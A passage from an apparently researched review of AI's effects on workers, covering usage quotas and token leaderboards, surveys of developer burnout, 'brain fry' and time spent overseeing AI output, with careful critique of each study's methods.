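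Computer logs from other companies offer limited support. Tech Times UK's *AI Was Supposed to Make Work Easier* (2026) reports an analysis of 9,140 office workers at 467 companies by ActivTrak, a firm that sells workplace monitoring software. The working day, from start to finish, averaged 8.4 to 9.1 hours for AI users, depending on how much they used it, and 7.6 hours for non-users. But employees who already worked long days may have been more likely to adopt AI. Heavy users also switched between applications only slightly more often than non-users, 1.1 times an hour compared with 0.95, or about one extra switch in an eight-hour day. The logs may miss some multitasking, though, because someone can supervise three agents in a single window.

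The ethnography is therefore good evidence that free access to AI can intensify work, and it gives a believable account of how. It cannot show how often this happens or how much of the strain came from AI.

### "AI practice", a proposed remedy

Ranganathan and Ye recommend that companies develop an "AI practice", a set of shared habits that limit when and how people use AI. It has three parts:

- **Pauses.** Before a major decision, staff stop briefly to raise a counterargument or to link the choice to the organisation's goals.
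- **Sequencing.** Teams collect updates that are not urgent and deal with them in batches, and they protect periods of uninterrupted work.
- **Time with colleagues.** Companies set aside time for check-ins and conversation, so that people don't spend the whole day alone with a tool.

No published trial appears to have tested the full set of habits or measured their effect on burnout. The closest experiment on pauses, reported in *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 297 workers to two groups. One group had to specify goals and break the task into parts before the AI drafted a professional brief, while the other used an ordinary chat window. The planning group wrote better briefs, including a second one written without the planning step, but found the work more mentally demanding and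 rated the AI as less helpful.

Such a pause may improve the work without making it less tiring. An employer that adds planning steps but keeps its targets the same has added a job demand. The experiment covered two tasks in one session, so it cannot show whether better planning saves people effort over several months, for example by giving them fewer drafts to correct.

In *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration*, Farach, Cambon and colleagues report an experiment loosely related to time with colleagues, run with 388 employees of a large retailer. Documents were of lower quality when a protocol required pairs to use AI together than when people could use it as they liked. This is evidence against making colleagues share an AI tool, but Ranganathan and Ye recommend conversation away from AI.

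The larger weakness of AI practice is that it doesn't change the amount of work. Someone who pauses before decisions and protects her mornings still has to do as much as her colleagues have come to expect, and she may make up the time in the evening. A manager who wanted to interrupt the cycle would have to agree with the team on how much work is enough and which new tasks people should hand back.

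## Software developers under pressure to use AI

Staff at the technology company could ignore its AI tools, but many software developers have less choice. Their employers set targets for how often they use AI or how much of their code it writes, and some consider the results in performance reviews. Like the insurance employee whose employer counted his use of the assistant, these developers face an added job demand and lose some autonomy.

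### Token counts and code quotas

Some companies set a minimum share of AI-written code. Huxiu's *AI使用纳入绩效考核* (2026), a Chinese article on AI in performance reviews, describes an internet company in Shenzhen that wants more than 80% of each programmer's code to come from AI. Missing the target affects the programmer's quarterly rating. Every day, programmers there post screenshots in a group chat to complain that the tracking system has counted AI-written code as handwritten. The head of AI models at the electronics company Xiaomi has said publicly that team members can resign if they have fewer than 100 AI conversations a day, which works out to about one every five minutes in an eight-hour day.

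Other companies count tokens, the small pieces of text that an AI system reads and writes. A token is about three-quarters of a word, according to ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI 'tokenmaxxing' fades* (2026). At Meta, an employee built a leaderboard that ranked some 85,000 colleagues by the tokens they used. Fortune (2026) reported in May that the total had passed 60 trillion in 30 days, or about 700 million per person. Nobody could read that much in a month, so a high rank mainly reflects keeping AI agents running. The leaderboard closed in April after its data leaked, but Meta had already told staff that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation in 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported that month.

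Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week. The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards* describes staff who had agents do unnecessary tasks to raise their token counts. Amazon had told employees that these counts would not affect their reviews, but several feared that managers were watching them anyway. In May, Amazon closed an internal AI leaderboard that an employee had created. In its October guidance for engineers, it calls usage figures "deeply flawed" as targets but keeps them as indicators, according to Tech Times' *Amazon Warns Engineers Against 'Tokenmaxxing' as AI Usage Targets Risk Backfiring* (2026). It also reassures engineers that it is "a finding, not a failing" if AI doesn't help with their work.

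Fear seems to drive some of this behaviour. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, a newsletter about the software industry, quotes a Microsoft engineer who used up tokens to avoid looking like a low user. An employee who chases first place may enjoy the contest, but for one who is trying not to stand out, the pressure is probably a hindrance demand.

Companies lost enthusiasm for token counts over the summer of 2026, mostly because of the bills, but they have continued to measure employees' use of AI. In December, Stoller (2026) reported in *Why one company won't reward workers for the time AI saves them* that companies were adding AI to their year-end performance reviews. The cybersecurity company Mimecast grades employees on their use of AI but gives no credit for using it only to save time.

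### What a quota does to the work

The best evidence on quotas comes from outside the software industry. In *When Less Is More*, Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied a large medical-device company that required about 5,000 employees to send at least 200 queries a month to an internal AI assistant. The rule got many people to try the assistant for the first time, but query counts clustered at exactly the required level, and 31% of queries were repeats or had nothing to do with work.

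The company later revised its incentives and halved the target at different times in different branches, so the researchers could compare branches before and after the change. Queries fell by 30%, and about nine-tenths of the drop was padding. Useful queries hardly changed. Monthly sales per salesperson rose by 7%, which suggests that the higher quota had reduced sales by more than the time spent typing three pointless questions a day would explain.

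Gong, Hou and colleagues measured queries and sales but not strain. *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing*, from DORA, a research programme on software teams, argues that token leaderboards can cause job insecurity, stress and burnout. It also mentions reports of developers hiding their best prompts from colleagues. If this is common, leaderboards also reduce a job resource, help from colleagues. DORA did not measure these effects.

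*Developers say AI use is driven by management pressure* (Sugue, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,000 developers in five countries by the software company Adaptavist. Of those surveyed, 52% said they used AI more than necessary in order to meet their employer's expectations, and 47% felt judged on how much they used it instead of on the quality of their work. AI had made 54% more anxious about their long-term career prospects, and the figure was 61% among those who felt forced to use it.

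The 54% includes the people who felt forced, so the gap between them and everyone else is wider than seven points. If they made up half the sample, 47% of the others would have reported more anxiety, a gap of 14 points. Even a gap that size would show only a correlation between feeling forced and reporting more anxiety. Developers who already worried about their careers may have been more likely to see encouragement as force, and companies that mandate AI may also be the ones cutting staff. No published study appears to have measured employees' strain before and after their employer introduced a usage target.

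### A survey of 442 developers

Feng, Afroz and Sarma (2026), in *From Gains to Strains*, made the most thorough attempt to link pressure to use AI with burnout. They emailed a survey to developers from 56 open-source communities, including projects run by companies such as Google and IBM. Of the 688 responses, 442 were valid. About 90% of the respondents were men, and most had more than ten years' experience.

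Respondents mostly rated statements on a five-point scale. Each of the first four measures in the table counted towards a combined score for demands or resources.

| Measure | Questions | Example of what they covered |
|---|---|---|
| Organisational pressure (demand) | 4 | Whether performance evaluations depend on using AI effectively |
| Workload (demand) | 4 | Having more work than one can do well |
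| Autonomy (resource) | 3 | Influence over how one carries out tasks |
| Learning resources (resource) | 1 | Whether the employer provides time, training and resources to master AI |
| View of AI | 1 | Feeling positive about using AI |
| Burnout | 4 | Feeling mentally and physically exhausted from work |

The researchers then estimated how strongly each score went with burnout when the others stayed the same. The standardised coefficients were 0.398 for demands, −0.360 for resources and −0.246 for a favourable view of AI. With D and R as in the earlier equation for strain and V for the view of AI, the predicted difference from average burnout is:

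0.398D − 0.360R − 0.246V

| Developer, compared with the average | D | R | V | Difference in burnout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More demands | 1 | 0 | 0 | +0.398 |
| More demands and more resources | 1 | 1 | 0 | +0.038 |
| More demands, more resources and a better view of AI | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.208 |
| More demands and fewer resources | 1 | −1 | 0 | +0.758 |

Developers whose demands and resources are both one standard deviation above average have almost average burnout. The difference of 0.038 is too small to distinguish from zero, because the coefficients for demands and resources each have a margin of error of about 0.08. Developers with the same high demands but fewer resources have burnout three-quarters of a standard deviation above average.

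The three scores together explain 39.8% of the variation in burnout, which matches the coefficient for demands only by coincidence. That is a lot for a questionnaire, but burnout among developers with identical scores would still typically differ from the model's prediction by about 0.78 standard deviations.

The respondents' comments help to explain the numbers. One wrote that "we are forced to use AI so a metric can be reported" to management. Another wrote, "The tools are fine, what they've done to leadership expectations is absolutely awful." A third, who was doing more work than before, felt that AI was helpful but not enough to justify what the employer now expected. Others could still choose when to use AI, including one who used it only where it seemed useful and otherwise worked as before.

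### Does support protect developers from the pressure?

Feng and colleagues conclude that adopting AI raises burnout by increasing job demands, and that resources "mitigate" the effect. "Mitigate" could mean that resources offset demands, as in the second row of the table, where the two mostly cancel out. It could also mean that resources buffer demands, that is, weaken the effect of demands on burnout. The model cannot test for buffering because it has no term for the interaction between demands and resources.

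Some respondents suggested that autonomy protected them, but people who can ignore AI are also under less pressure to use it, so their comments don't show that it did. If the effects of demands and resources simply add up, an employer that raises demands by one standard deviation has to raise resources by about 1.1 standard deviations to keep burnout the same. A single training course is unlikely to raise resources that much.

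Part of the link between demands and burnout comes from overlap between the survey questions. One burnout question is about whether the workload is manageable, and the workload score includes having more work than one can do well. A developer who agrees that she has too much work will almost inevitably also report an unmanageable workload, even if she sleeps well and likes her job. The burnout score also counts insecurity about one's future at the company as a sign of reduced effectiveness, but a developer can be very good at her job and still expect to lose it. AI could therefore raise the burnout score just by making developers fear for their jobs. In Feng and colleagues' statistical checks, the scores were distinct enough to treat as separate, but the wording of the questions still overlaps.

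It is also unclear how much the result has to do with AI. Workload contributed more to the demands score than organisational pressure did, and autonomy contributed more to the resources score than learning resources did. But the published example questions on workload and autonomy don't mention AI. The contribution of organisational pressure, which does concern AI, fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.064). Feng and colleagues asked how often people used AI but did not use the answers to predict burnout. Their main finding is therefore that overworked developers with little autonomy have more burnout, which fits decades of research on other jobs. It only weakly supports the idea that AI created the overload.

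The study also has the usual weaknesses of a one-off survey. For example, low burnout could cause a favourable view of AI, because rested people have more patience with new software.

### More pressure and more training at large firms

Feng and colleagues also looked at how demands and resources varied with employer size, using four categories from fewer than 50 employees to 5,000 or more. With each step up in size, organisational pressure rose by 0.41 points, access to learning resources rose by 0.28 and autonomy fell by 0.13, on scales built from the five-point answers.

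Burnout did not differ significantly by company size, although pressure to use AI did. Better training may offset some of the pressure at large firms, or the pressure may matter less for burnout than workload, which was similar at firms of every size. The second explanation fits the main result, to which organisational pressure contributed only weakly.

More experienced developers had more autonomy and slightly more access to training. People who mainly write code felt about half a point more pressure than those in roles such as technical writing. The developers under most pressure are therefore probably those who write code at large companies, and junior staff among them have the least say in how they respond.

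Of 361 people who described their employer's help with learning AI, 22% had received nothing useful and about 30% mentioned internal training, such as workshops. Another 15% taught themselves, often in their own time and at their own expense. Self-teaching was more common at small firms, so a developer at a start-up may avoid the corporate targets but spend her evenings catching up. According to Huxiu, some Chinese programmers pay 500 to 1,000 yuan a month for heavy AI use when a small employer doesn't cover it. One complained that the employer benefited from the efficiency while the workload stayed the same.

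### Responsibility for code they did not write

One respondent in *From Gains to Strains* got through "mountains of work" with AI but added, "I am losing my passion for the work." A model built on workload and autonomy captures little of this kind of loss. Two September 2026 studies of software professionals describe it in more detail.

Alami and colleagues interviewed 21 people at a Danish software company with 1,200 employees, about a year after it introduced AI tools. The company did not require anyone to use AI, but it rated AI use on a scale from one to five, where the top level meant working with AI agents. It wanted staff to reach the upper levels, and managers saw progress up the scale as a sign of success. Even so, a test manager called the measuring "very offensive and uncomfortable" and linked it to news of layoffs elsewhere.

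The company also lacked clear rules on AI. Some of its clients, which include public health and tax authorities, restrict the tools it can use. One manager had heard staff say that they did nothing because they did not know what was allowed. These employees were expected to use more AI without a basic job resource, knowing what they could safely do.

Developers remained responsible for the result even when AI had written the code. One engineer had to connect an app to two phone systems he did not understand well. He no longer dreaded the task, since AI could propose a solution, but he wondered whether he could vouch for it. "It eases the load, but it increases the anxiety of doing something wrong," he told the researchers. A survey question about workload would have shown the lighter load but missed this new demand.

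De Souza Santos and colleagues found the same complaint in written answers to open questions from a broader sample of 121 software professionals in 26 countries. Twenty-two described having less ownership of their code or less control over it while still being responsible for it. Twenty-eight wrote that faster work had raised expectations or left them less time to learn. One respondent reported that their bosses now gave them more work to do in less time. Managers who believe that AI makes everything faster can create this kind of pressure without setting usage targets.

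### The loss of authorship

Loss of authorship differs from overload and worry about mistakes. An engineer in the Danish study used to see himself as someone who writes code and now felt like someone who "prompts an AI and then reads the code". Another was proud of how quickly he could find his way around a large program, a skill that had taken years to build and no longer counted for much. A third felt that a machine had made the finished product.

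All ten software engineers whom Alami and colleagues interviewed described a disrupted sense of professional identity and less meaning or satisfaction in their work. None of the three testers or five senior managers described a disrupted identity, and only one of the three architects did. The researchers suggest that the loss depends on whether AI takes over the work that shows people's skill. Testers judge software that others write, and one of them enjoyed using AI to find gaps in her tests.

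The architect who missed working on the code and called himself a "prompt monkey" also made the most enthusiastic comment in the study. He was delighted to have "a developer in my back pocket" who could build prototypes for him. His case supports the view that stimulating and harmful technostress are separate states, since he experienced both.

In the job demands–resources model, authorship is a resource because writing a working program gives developers a sense of achievement and shows them what they can do. Developers who lose it might become distant from their work without being exhausted, and a lighter workload wouldn't restore their satisfaction. Alami and colleagues make a similar point about training and job guarantees, which leave developers with valuable skills but fewer chances to use them.

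Some of the engineers tried to protect what they valued. One began each day by coding by hand, and another set aside time to work without AI. Others redefined their job as delivering software instead of writing code, which let them take credit for the result. These habits take effort, and a usage target would make some of them harder to keep. At the Shenzhen company, a programmer who wrote code by hand for two hours every morning would risk falling below the 80% quota. One Danish engineer said he didn't cope with the mental burden and just kept going.

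Both studies probably give a darker picture than a random sample of developers would. De Souza Santos and colleagues asked for experiences of AI making work harder or more stressful, so their counts show which difficulties people mention but not how common those are. Even so, 13 respondents reported no difficult experience, and 29 saw AI as a career opportunity. Alami and colleagues counted everyone who mentioned a problem at least once, which does not show how serious it was. The company's AI programme director recruited the participants and knew who they were, though this would more likely have discouraged complaints. Neither group has published a measure of burnout.

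Age may explain some of the difference between the two studies. The Danish participants had a median of 20 years in the industry, and most had built their careers on writing code by hand. In the international study, more than 60% of respondents had worked in software for five years or less, and fewer than one in five mentioned a loss of ownership or control. A short written answer is also less likely than a 50-minute interview to bring up questions of identity. Developers who learned to program with AI may never miss writing every line themselves, and older colleagues may come to miss it less, but finding out would take years of interviews with the same people.

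## Workers who check and supervise AI output

Some workers in marketing, finance and human resources have had a similar experience to the engineer who felt that his job had become prompting an AI and reading its code. Boston Consulting Group (BCG) surveyed 11,749 office workers, from junior staff to senior leaders, in 14 countries and regions for *AI at Work* (2026). In the survey, 52% said AI had increased the time they spent reviewing and correcting its output, and 47% said their role had shifted towards managing and directing it. This work, called AI oversight, is a job demand even when the tool is worth having, and some people find it more tiring than doing the task themselves.

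### Why checking can tire people more than doing

One reason is that decisions come faster. In the insurance office, an employee who wrote her own letters at 15 minutes each had to decide four times an hour whether a letter was fit to send. With the AI assistant a letter takes seven minutes, so she decides eight or nine times an hour. Each decision is no harder than before, but she no longer has the typing in between. If she ran several AI agents at once, finished work would pile up faster than she could read it. BCG's Julie Bedard said in *‘AI brain fry’ is real* (Rogelberg, 2026) that people were getting more done but felt "like there were too many decisions to make". Volume and checking also seem to be separate burdens. In *Defining AI Fatigue in Academic Contexts* (2026), 310 participants reported mental strain, some of it from the amount of AI text and some from checking it repeatedly.

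AI's mistakes are also hard to see. Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues (2026), in *The Work AI Index 2026*, point out that typos and clumsy sentences used to be a sign that a document might have deeper faults. AI output is polished whether or not it is right, so checkers can't concentrate on the parts that look careless. They also have to reconstruct what an author would already know, such as where a figure came from. One person Alami and colleagues interviewed had to work harder with AI because "I need to look through the result line by line, I'm accountable for it". Checkers who trust the tool and skim will be less tired but will let more errors through.

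Switching between tools adds to the effort. Hinds and colleagues found that 77% of AI users work with more than one AI tool a week, and that 60% sometimes give the same instruction to several because the first answer wasn't good enough. Each time, they have to explain the task again and compare answers that may contradict each other. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a research review, warns that too many plausible options can leave people confused or unable to decide.

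Overseeing AI may not get easier with practice the way overseeing a person does. In HR Brew's *Is AI making work harder?* (2026), the workplace consultant Leah Buck says colleagues learn each other's strengths and weaknesses, while an AI agent's output can change from one day to the next. She also thinks AI takes the creative work people find energising and leaves them with reviewing and coordinating. That is one consultant's opinion, but in BCG's survey 67% of respondents said AI had taken over simpler tasks and left them with complex, high-stakes work.

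### The "brain fry" survey

The best-known study of this kind of tiredness is *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026), published in the *Harvard Business Review* in March. The researchers, from BCG and the University of California, Riverside, surveyed 1,488 full-time American workers at large companies in January 2026. Among those who used AI, 14% reported "brain fry", which the researchers define as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity. People described a buzzing feeling, mental fog, headaches and slower decisions. A finance director who had gone back and forth with AI over a piece of work could no longer tell whether it made sense, and had to leave it until the next day.

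The 14% comes from a single yes-or-no question, which Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) quotes. It asked whether people had *ever* had such fatigue, so one bad afternoon counts the same as daily fatigue. It also asked them to identify the cause, and someone who slept badly and then spent the day with a chatbot may blame the chatbot. Rates ranged from 26% in marketing to 6% in legal work.

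The researchers also compared scores for fatigue and other kinds of strain between groups of workers. Search Engine Journal's *Marketers Report Highest Rates Of AI ‘Brain Fry,’ Report Finds* and ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI* give the main differences:

| Workers who reported this | Outcome | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| AI tools that need a lot of direct monitoring | Mental effort | 14% higher |
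| AI tools that need a lot of direct monitoring | Mental fatigue | 12% higher |
| AI tools that need a lot of direct monitoring | Information overload | 19% higher |
| An employer that expects more output because of AI | Mental fatigue | 12% higher |
| A manager who takes time to answer questions about AI | Mental fatigue | 15% lower |
| An employer that values work-life balance | Mental fatigue | 28% lower |
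| Using AI to replace repetitive tasks | Burnout | 15% lower |
| Using AI to replace repetitive tasks | Mental fatigue | No lower |

Percentage differences in questionnaire scores are hard to interpret because they depend on how the answers are numbered. Suppose workers with little monitoring to do average 2.5 for fatigue on a scale from 1 to 5, and those with a lot average 2.8, a 12% difference. If the same answers were numbered from 0 to 4, the averages would be 1.5 and 1.8, a 20% difference. The gap between heavy and light oversight is probably real but modest, and the percentages can't be compared with those from other surveys.

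Oversight was most strongly associated with fatigue, followed by a workload that had grown because of AI. Bedard and colleagues argue that this combination makes people answerable for more results, from more tools, in the same number of hours. The engineers who had to correct their colleagues' AI-written code were in this position without choosing it.

Workers rated themselves more productive with two AI tools than with one, and slightly more productive with three, but the ratings fell with four or more. Dividing attention among that many tools may make people less productive, but people may also add a fourth tool because the first three don't suit their work. Marketers used the most tools of any group in Hinds and colleagues' survey, 3.1 on average compared with 2.6 overall, and reported the most brain fry in BCG's survey. They also do the kind of creative work that Buck says AI takes away,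 so their fatigue may come from losing that work rather than from the number of tools.

People with brain fry scored 33% higher on decision fatigue, the feeling of being worn down by making choices, and 39% higher on making major errors. The Decoder's *Study warns of "AI Brain Fry" as workers hit cognitive limits* reports the second figure as 39% more major errors, but also notes that all the data are self-reported. Nobody counted the mistakes, and tired people may remember more of them. Of those with brain fry, 34% intended to quit, compared with 25% of the others. Employees who already want to leave may be more likely to call their AI use excessive, which could explain some of this nine-point gap.

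### Lower burnout without less fatigue

The survey's most useful result, shown in the last two rows of the table, is that workers who used AI to replace repetitive tasks had lower burnout scores but were just as mentally tired as other workers. Bedard and colleagues put this down to the difference between acute mental fatigue and burnout, which questionnaires mostly measure as physical and emotional distress.

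An invoice clerk who spends two hours a day copying figures from one form to another needs patience but not much thought. If AI does the copying, she has less tedium and more time for work she cares about. She may also see more of her colleagues. The CHRO Association, an American body for heads of human resources, reports that people who used AI for such tasks felt more socially connected to their peers. Her job becomes more interesting but no less tiring, because she now has to check the copied figures and deal with the invoices that the AI could not match, both of which need her full attention.

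In UNLEASH's *Your employees have AI brain fry & it's affecting your business* (2026), Gabriella Kellerman, another of the researchers, says that the people with brain fry did not have burnout, and warns that an employer who monitors only burnout will miss the problem. A company that asks only whether staff are mentally tired could also miss the relief that AI has brought to a dull job.

Brain fry and burnout may not stay separate. The survey covered only January 2026, and Bakker and de Vries's model, in which acute strain gradually turns into lasting burnout, would predict the same pattern early on. Brain fry could be a first stage that had not yet affected burnout scores, or it could fade as people learn which output needs checking. Autonomy could also explain the lower burnout among people who automate repetitive tasks. Employees who can decide which tasks to hand over probably have more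 autonomy than those who can't, and people with more autonomy tend to have less burnout with or without AI.

### Managers and work-life balance

A manager who answers questions about AI is a job resource and might reduce fatigue. For example, an employee who learns that internal summaries need only a quick look can save her concentration for the figures that go to clients. The CHRO Association reports that unspoken pressure from employers to use AI was associated with fatigue, while a clear AI strategy was associated with less burnout.

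The difference linked to work-life balance is the largest in the table, and more than twice the size of the one linked to oversight. But valuing work-life balance has little to do with AI. Companies that value it probably also have shorter hours, fewer evening messages and enough staff, so their employees would be less tired whatever software they used. For employers, improving ordinary working conditions is therefore at least as promising a place to start as redesigning the AI tools.

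Tired people may also judge their managers and employers more harshly, which would inflate both differences. Neither difference is evidence that a helpful manager or employer buffers the effect of heavy oversight.

The Decoder points out that BCG earns money by advising companies on introducing AI. It gains little from reporting that AI exhausts people, but much from the idea that well-managed AI does not, so the findings on managers deserve more scepticism than the finding on oversight. Bedard and colleagues recommend limiting the number of AI agents each person oversees. This is a sensible precaution, but it rests on people's ratings of their own productivity, and no employer in the survey had tried such a limit.

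### 6.4 hours a week of "botsitting"

Hinds and colleagues tried to measure how much time overseeing AI takes. Between December 2025 and January 2026, they surveyed 6,000 full-time workers in the United States, Britain and Australia who do most of their work on a computer. The researchers work with the Work AI Institute, which is sponsored by Glean, an AI company, according to the Miami Herald. One of them, Aruna Ranganathan, also co-led the eight-month study of the technology company.

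On average, these workers spent 6.4 hours a week on what Hinds and colleagues call "botsitting", the work of making AI usable. Supplying the AI with background information took 2.3 hours, reviewing its output 2.2 hours and fixing problems 1.7 hours. Cleaning up afterwards and switching between tools took the rest. Botsitting took 37% of the time people spent on AI, slightly more than the 36% they spent using it to produce work. Learning about the tools and building agents took the remaining 27%.

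The same workers estimated that AI saved them 11 hours a week. If they had not already subtracted the time they spent botsitting, their net saving was 4.6 hours. Paul Leonardi, one of the researchers, told the Miami Herald that most people don't realise how much time they spend working on the tools, which suggests the lower figure is closer to the truth, though both figures rely on workers' memory.

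Fixing problems was the task most strongly linked to exhaustion. Hinds and colleagues give it an "exhaustion multiplier" of 1.4, compared with 1.2 for supplying information and 1.1 for reviewing output. Reading a draft may therefore be less exhausting than working out why it is wrong and trying again. Workers said that 36% of their sessions with AI failed and needed a restart or substantial rework.

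People who said AI had improved both their productivity and the quality of their work spent 40% of their AI time overseeing it ("botsitting"), compared with 33% for those who reported no such gains. Some of this work, such as checking an important result or learning what the tool does badly, is a challenge demand. Retyping the same background into a third tool is a hindrance demand. An employer that cut oversight time across the board would reduce both kinds.

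The three countries also differed in the share of workers who said their AI tools could not access information critical to their jobs (see the column on missing information). Oversight time can't explain this difference.

| Country | Share of AI time spent on botsitting | Worn out by AI tools | Critical information missing | Enough training and support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 38% | 30% | 50% | 62% |
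| United States | 36% | 33% | 53% | 54% |
| Australia | 38% | 43% | 58% | 57% |

British and Australian workers spent the same share of their AI time on oversight, but far more Australians felt worn out. Across the three countries, exhaustion rose with missing information but had no consistent relationship with training. A comparison of three countries is weak evidence, but the pattern among individuals was similar. Of those whose AI tools lacked the information they needed, 50% felt worn out, compared with 18% of the others. In the job demands–resources model, a tool that can find the right file is a resource because it spares people the 2.3 hours of explaining. However, Glean sells software that connects AI to a company's information, so this conclusion would help its business. Common-method bias could also explain part of the gap in exhaustion.

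The survey also shows how much the wording of a question matters. A third of its American respondents felt worn out by AI tools, while 14% had brain fry in BCG's survey of the same period. The samples differ, and Hinds and colleagues acknowledge that theirs overrepresents senior staff, technology workers and AI users. But "worn out", which could mean tired, bored or annoyed, is also a much easier description to agree with than fatigue beyond one's cognitive capacity. Neither percentage is a reliable estimate of how many workers AI exhausts.

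### Satisfaction and mental demands

In BCG's survey of 11,749 people, 9,923 used AI regularly. Of these regular users, 67% said work had become more enjoyable since they began using AI, and 41% said their cognitive load had increased. Leaders reported both changes most often, at 77% and 48%, compared with 57% and 37% for staff without management duties.

These percentages could describe largely different people, because only 8% of users must belong to both groups (67 + 41 − 100). But BCG also found that users whose cognitive load had increased were more likely to enjoy work than those whose load had not. The gap was 43 percentage points among people who had used AI for less than six months and 21 points among those with more than a year's experience. The extra mental work therefore seems to be a challenge demand for many users, though the pleasure in it may wear off. However, the newcomers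 and the veterans are different people, and those who disliked AI most had probably stopped using it, which would exclude them from the comparison.

BCG calls the 41% "increased mental strain", but the question was about cognitive load. A product manager whose work now makes her think harder could report a higher load and be glad of it. The survey is good evidence that AI changes how much thinking a job takes, but weaker evidence that it wears people out. Like the brain fry survey, it comes from a company that advises on AI strategy, and one of its main conclusions is that a clear AI strategy keeps employees happy.

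### Measuring the effort directly

All three surveys depend on people noticing how tired they are. White, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, measured effort with a method from research on distracted driving. Twenty computer science students read short pieces of code, some with Google's Gemini chatbot open on a second screen and some without. A small motor on the shoulder or arm vibrated every three to five seconds, and the students pressed a button as soon as they felt it. People respond more slowly when another task takes up more of their attention.

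With AI available, the students' reactions were 11.2% slower overall. The researchers had removed the periods when students were typing to the chatbot, so typing doesn't explain the difference. Reactions were 12.7% slower while the students read the code and still 6.9% slower during a quiz afterwards, when they no longer had the chatbot. Quiz scores were nearly the same, at 3.22 out of 4 with AI and 3.23 without, but many students got full marks, so harder code might have shown a benefit.

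The students did not rate the work with AI as significantly more demanding. White and colleagues conclude that people fail to notice the extra effort. If so, surveys may understate how tiring AI is, which would partly offset the tendency of unhappy employees to blame AI. The radiologists in the German study of prostate scans similarly took longer with AI without rating their workload significantly higher. But White and colleagues had 8,048 reaction times to analyse and only six workload ratings from each student, so the ratings could easily have missed a small difference.

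The experiment also differs from AI oversight at work. The chatbot explained code that people had written, and the students did not have to approve its output. They spent a few minutes on each piece of code, long enough to measure mental load but not the fatigue that builds up over a day. Guangrui Fan and colleagues' experiment on AI coding assistants is a closer match. According to CHI 2026 map's review, *When Help Hurts*, they measured the hidden burden of verifying the code, linked it to stress and fatigue, and isolated the effect of the assistant's interface. Some of the strain may therefore depend on how software presents its output, which an employer can change by choosing a different tool.

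Checking does not always add to mental load. The doctors in Hawaii found it much less demanding to correct an AI scribe's draft than to write the note themselves. They could compare the draft with what they had just heard in the room with the patient. The students, by contrast, had to understand unfamiliar code and the chatbot's explanation of it at the same time.

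## Employees surveyed repeatedly over weeks

Burnout builds up over weeks or months, so researchers have to survey the same people more than once to find out whether AI use leads to it. Few have done so. Some of these surveys also test whether a resource, such as confidence with AI, protects people from the strain.

Wang and Li (2026), in *Workplace AI Usage, Intrinsic Motivation, and Job Burnout*, surveyed 313 Chinese employees twice, one month apart. All of them had used AI at work, in jobs that included marketing, finance and management. Both times they answered three sets of questions:

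- **AI use.** Three statements, such as "I use AI to accomplish most of my job functions".
- **Intrinsic motivation.** Four statements about working out of interest and enjoyment.
- **Burnout.** The 15 questions of the general version of the Maslach Burnout Inventory.

### How cross-lagged analysis works

In the first survey, heavier users of AI had higher burnout scores (a correlation of 0.29), but this can't show which came first. Wang and Li therefore used cross-lagged analysis, which predicts each person's answers in the later survey from all their answers in the earlier one. They also held age and income fixed. In the equations below, B, A and M stand for burnout, AI use and intrinsic motivation in the first survey, in standard deviations from the average.

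burnout a month later = 0.717B + 0.110A − 0.177M

AI use a month later = 0.142B + 0.676A + 0.038M

motivation a month later = −0.119B − 0.111A + 0.644M

The best predictor of each score is the same person's earlier score, because people usually change little in a month. The other coefficients are "cross-lagged", meaning that each relates one variable to a different variable a month later. Only the coefficient of 0.038 is too small to distinguish from zero.

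If two employees had the same burnout and motivation in the first survey, but one used AI more by one standard deviation, the heavier user's predicted burnout a month later was 0.11 standard deviations higher. That is about two points on a total score that can run from 15 to 105. Average burnout in the whole sample rose by five points over the same month, from 46 to 51, while AI use rose only slightly. This rise, which Wang and Li suggest was ordinary short-term fluctuation, was larger than the increase predicted by a large difference in AI use. The other predictors explained 73.6% of the variation in later burnout, and adding AI use raised this to 74.5%.

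Small monthly effects can add up. After one month, the heavier user's lead in AI use has shrunk to 0.676 standard deviations and her motivation is 0.111 lower than the other employee's. If the same coefficients applied every month, the gap in burnout would be about 0.17 standard deviations after two months (0.717 × 0.110 + 0.110 × 0.676 + 0.177 × 0.111). It would peak at about 0.21, or four points, after four months, then slowly shrink as the two employees' AI use became more similar. Two surveys can't show whether the effect repeats every month.

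### Feeling less capable rather than exhausted

Wang and Li repeated the analysis for each of the three dimensions of burnout. AI use most strongly predicted a reduced sense of professional efficacy (0.303), followed by cynicism, or feeling distant from one's job (0.124). Its link with exhaustion (0.075) was not statistically significant.

This resembles what the Danish software engineers described when AI took over the work that showed their skill. It may also help explain why Bedard and colleagues found less burnout among people who handed repetitive tasks to AI, since a score based mostly on physical and emotional distress would barely reflect a loss of competence.

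Wang and Li explain the loss of competence using self-determination theory, which holds that people find work interesting when they feel capable and have some say in how they do it. An employee who lets AI write her analyses gets fewer chances to feel capable or in control. Heavy AI use may also make people worry about their careers, which could add to the strain. Wang and Li did not measure these worries or employees' feelings of competence and autonomy, so both explanations remain untested.

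The researchers tested whether a loss of interest in the work connects AI use with later burnout. People who used AI more had lower motivation a month later (−0.111), and people with lower motivation had more burnout a month later (−0.177). Multiplying the two coefficients gives an indirect effect of about 0.02. This is statistically significant but less than a fifth the size of the 0.110 link between AI use and burnout, so most of that link must have other causes.

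The motivation result is also odd. In the first survey, heavier users were slightly more motivated than others (a correlation of 0.12). If AI steadily wore down people's interest in their work, heavy users should already have been less motivated, since they had been using AI before the survey began. Many may have been new users whose enthusiasm was fading, or the result may be partly due to chance or to the way the analysis holds other variables fixed. The method also assumes that the links between variables stay the same from month to month, which two surveys can't test.

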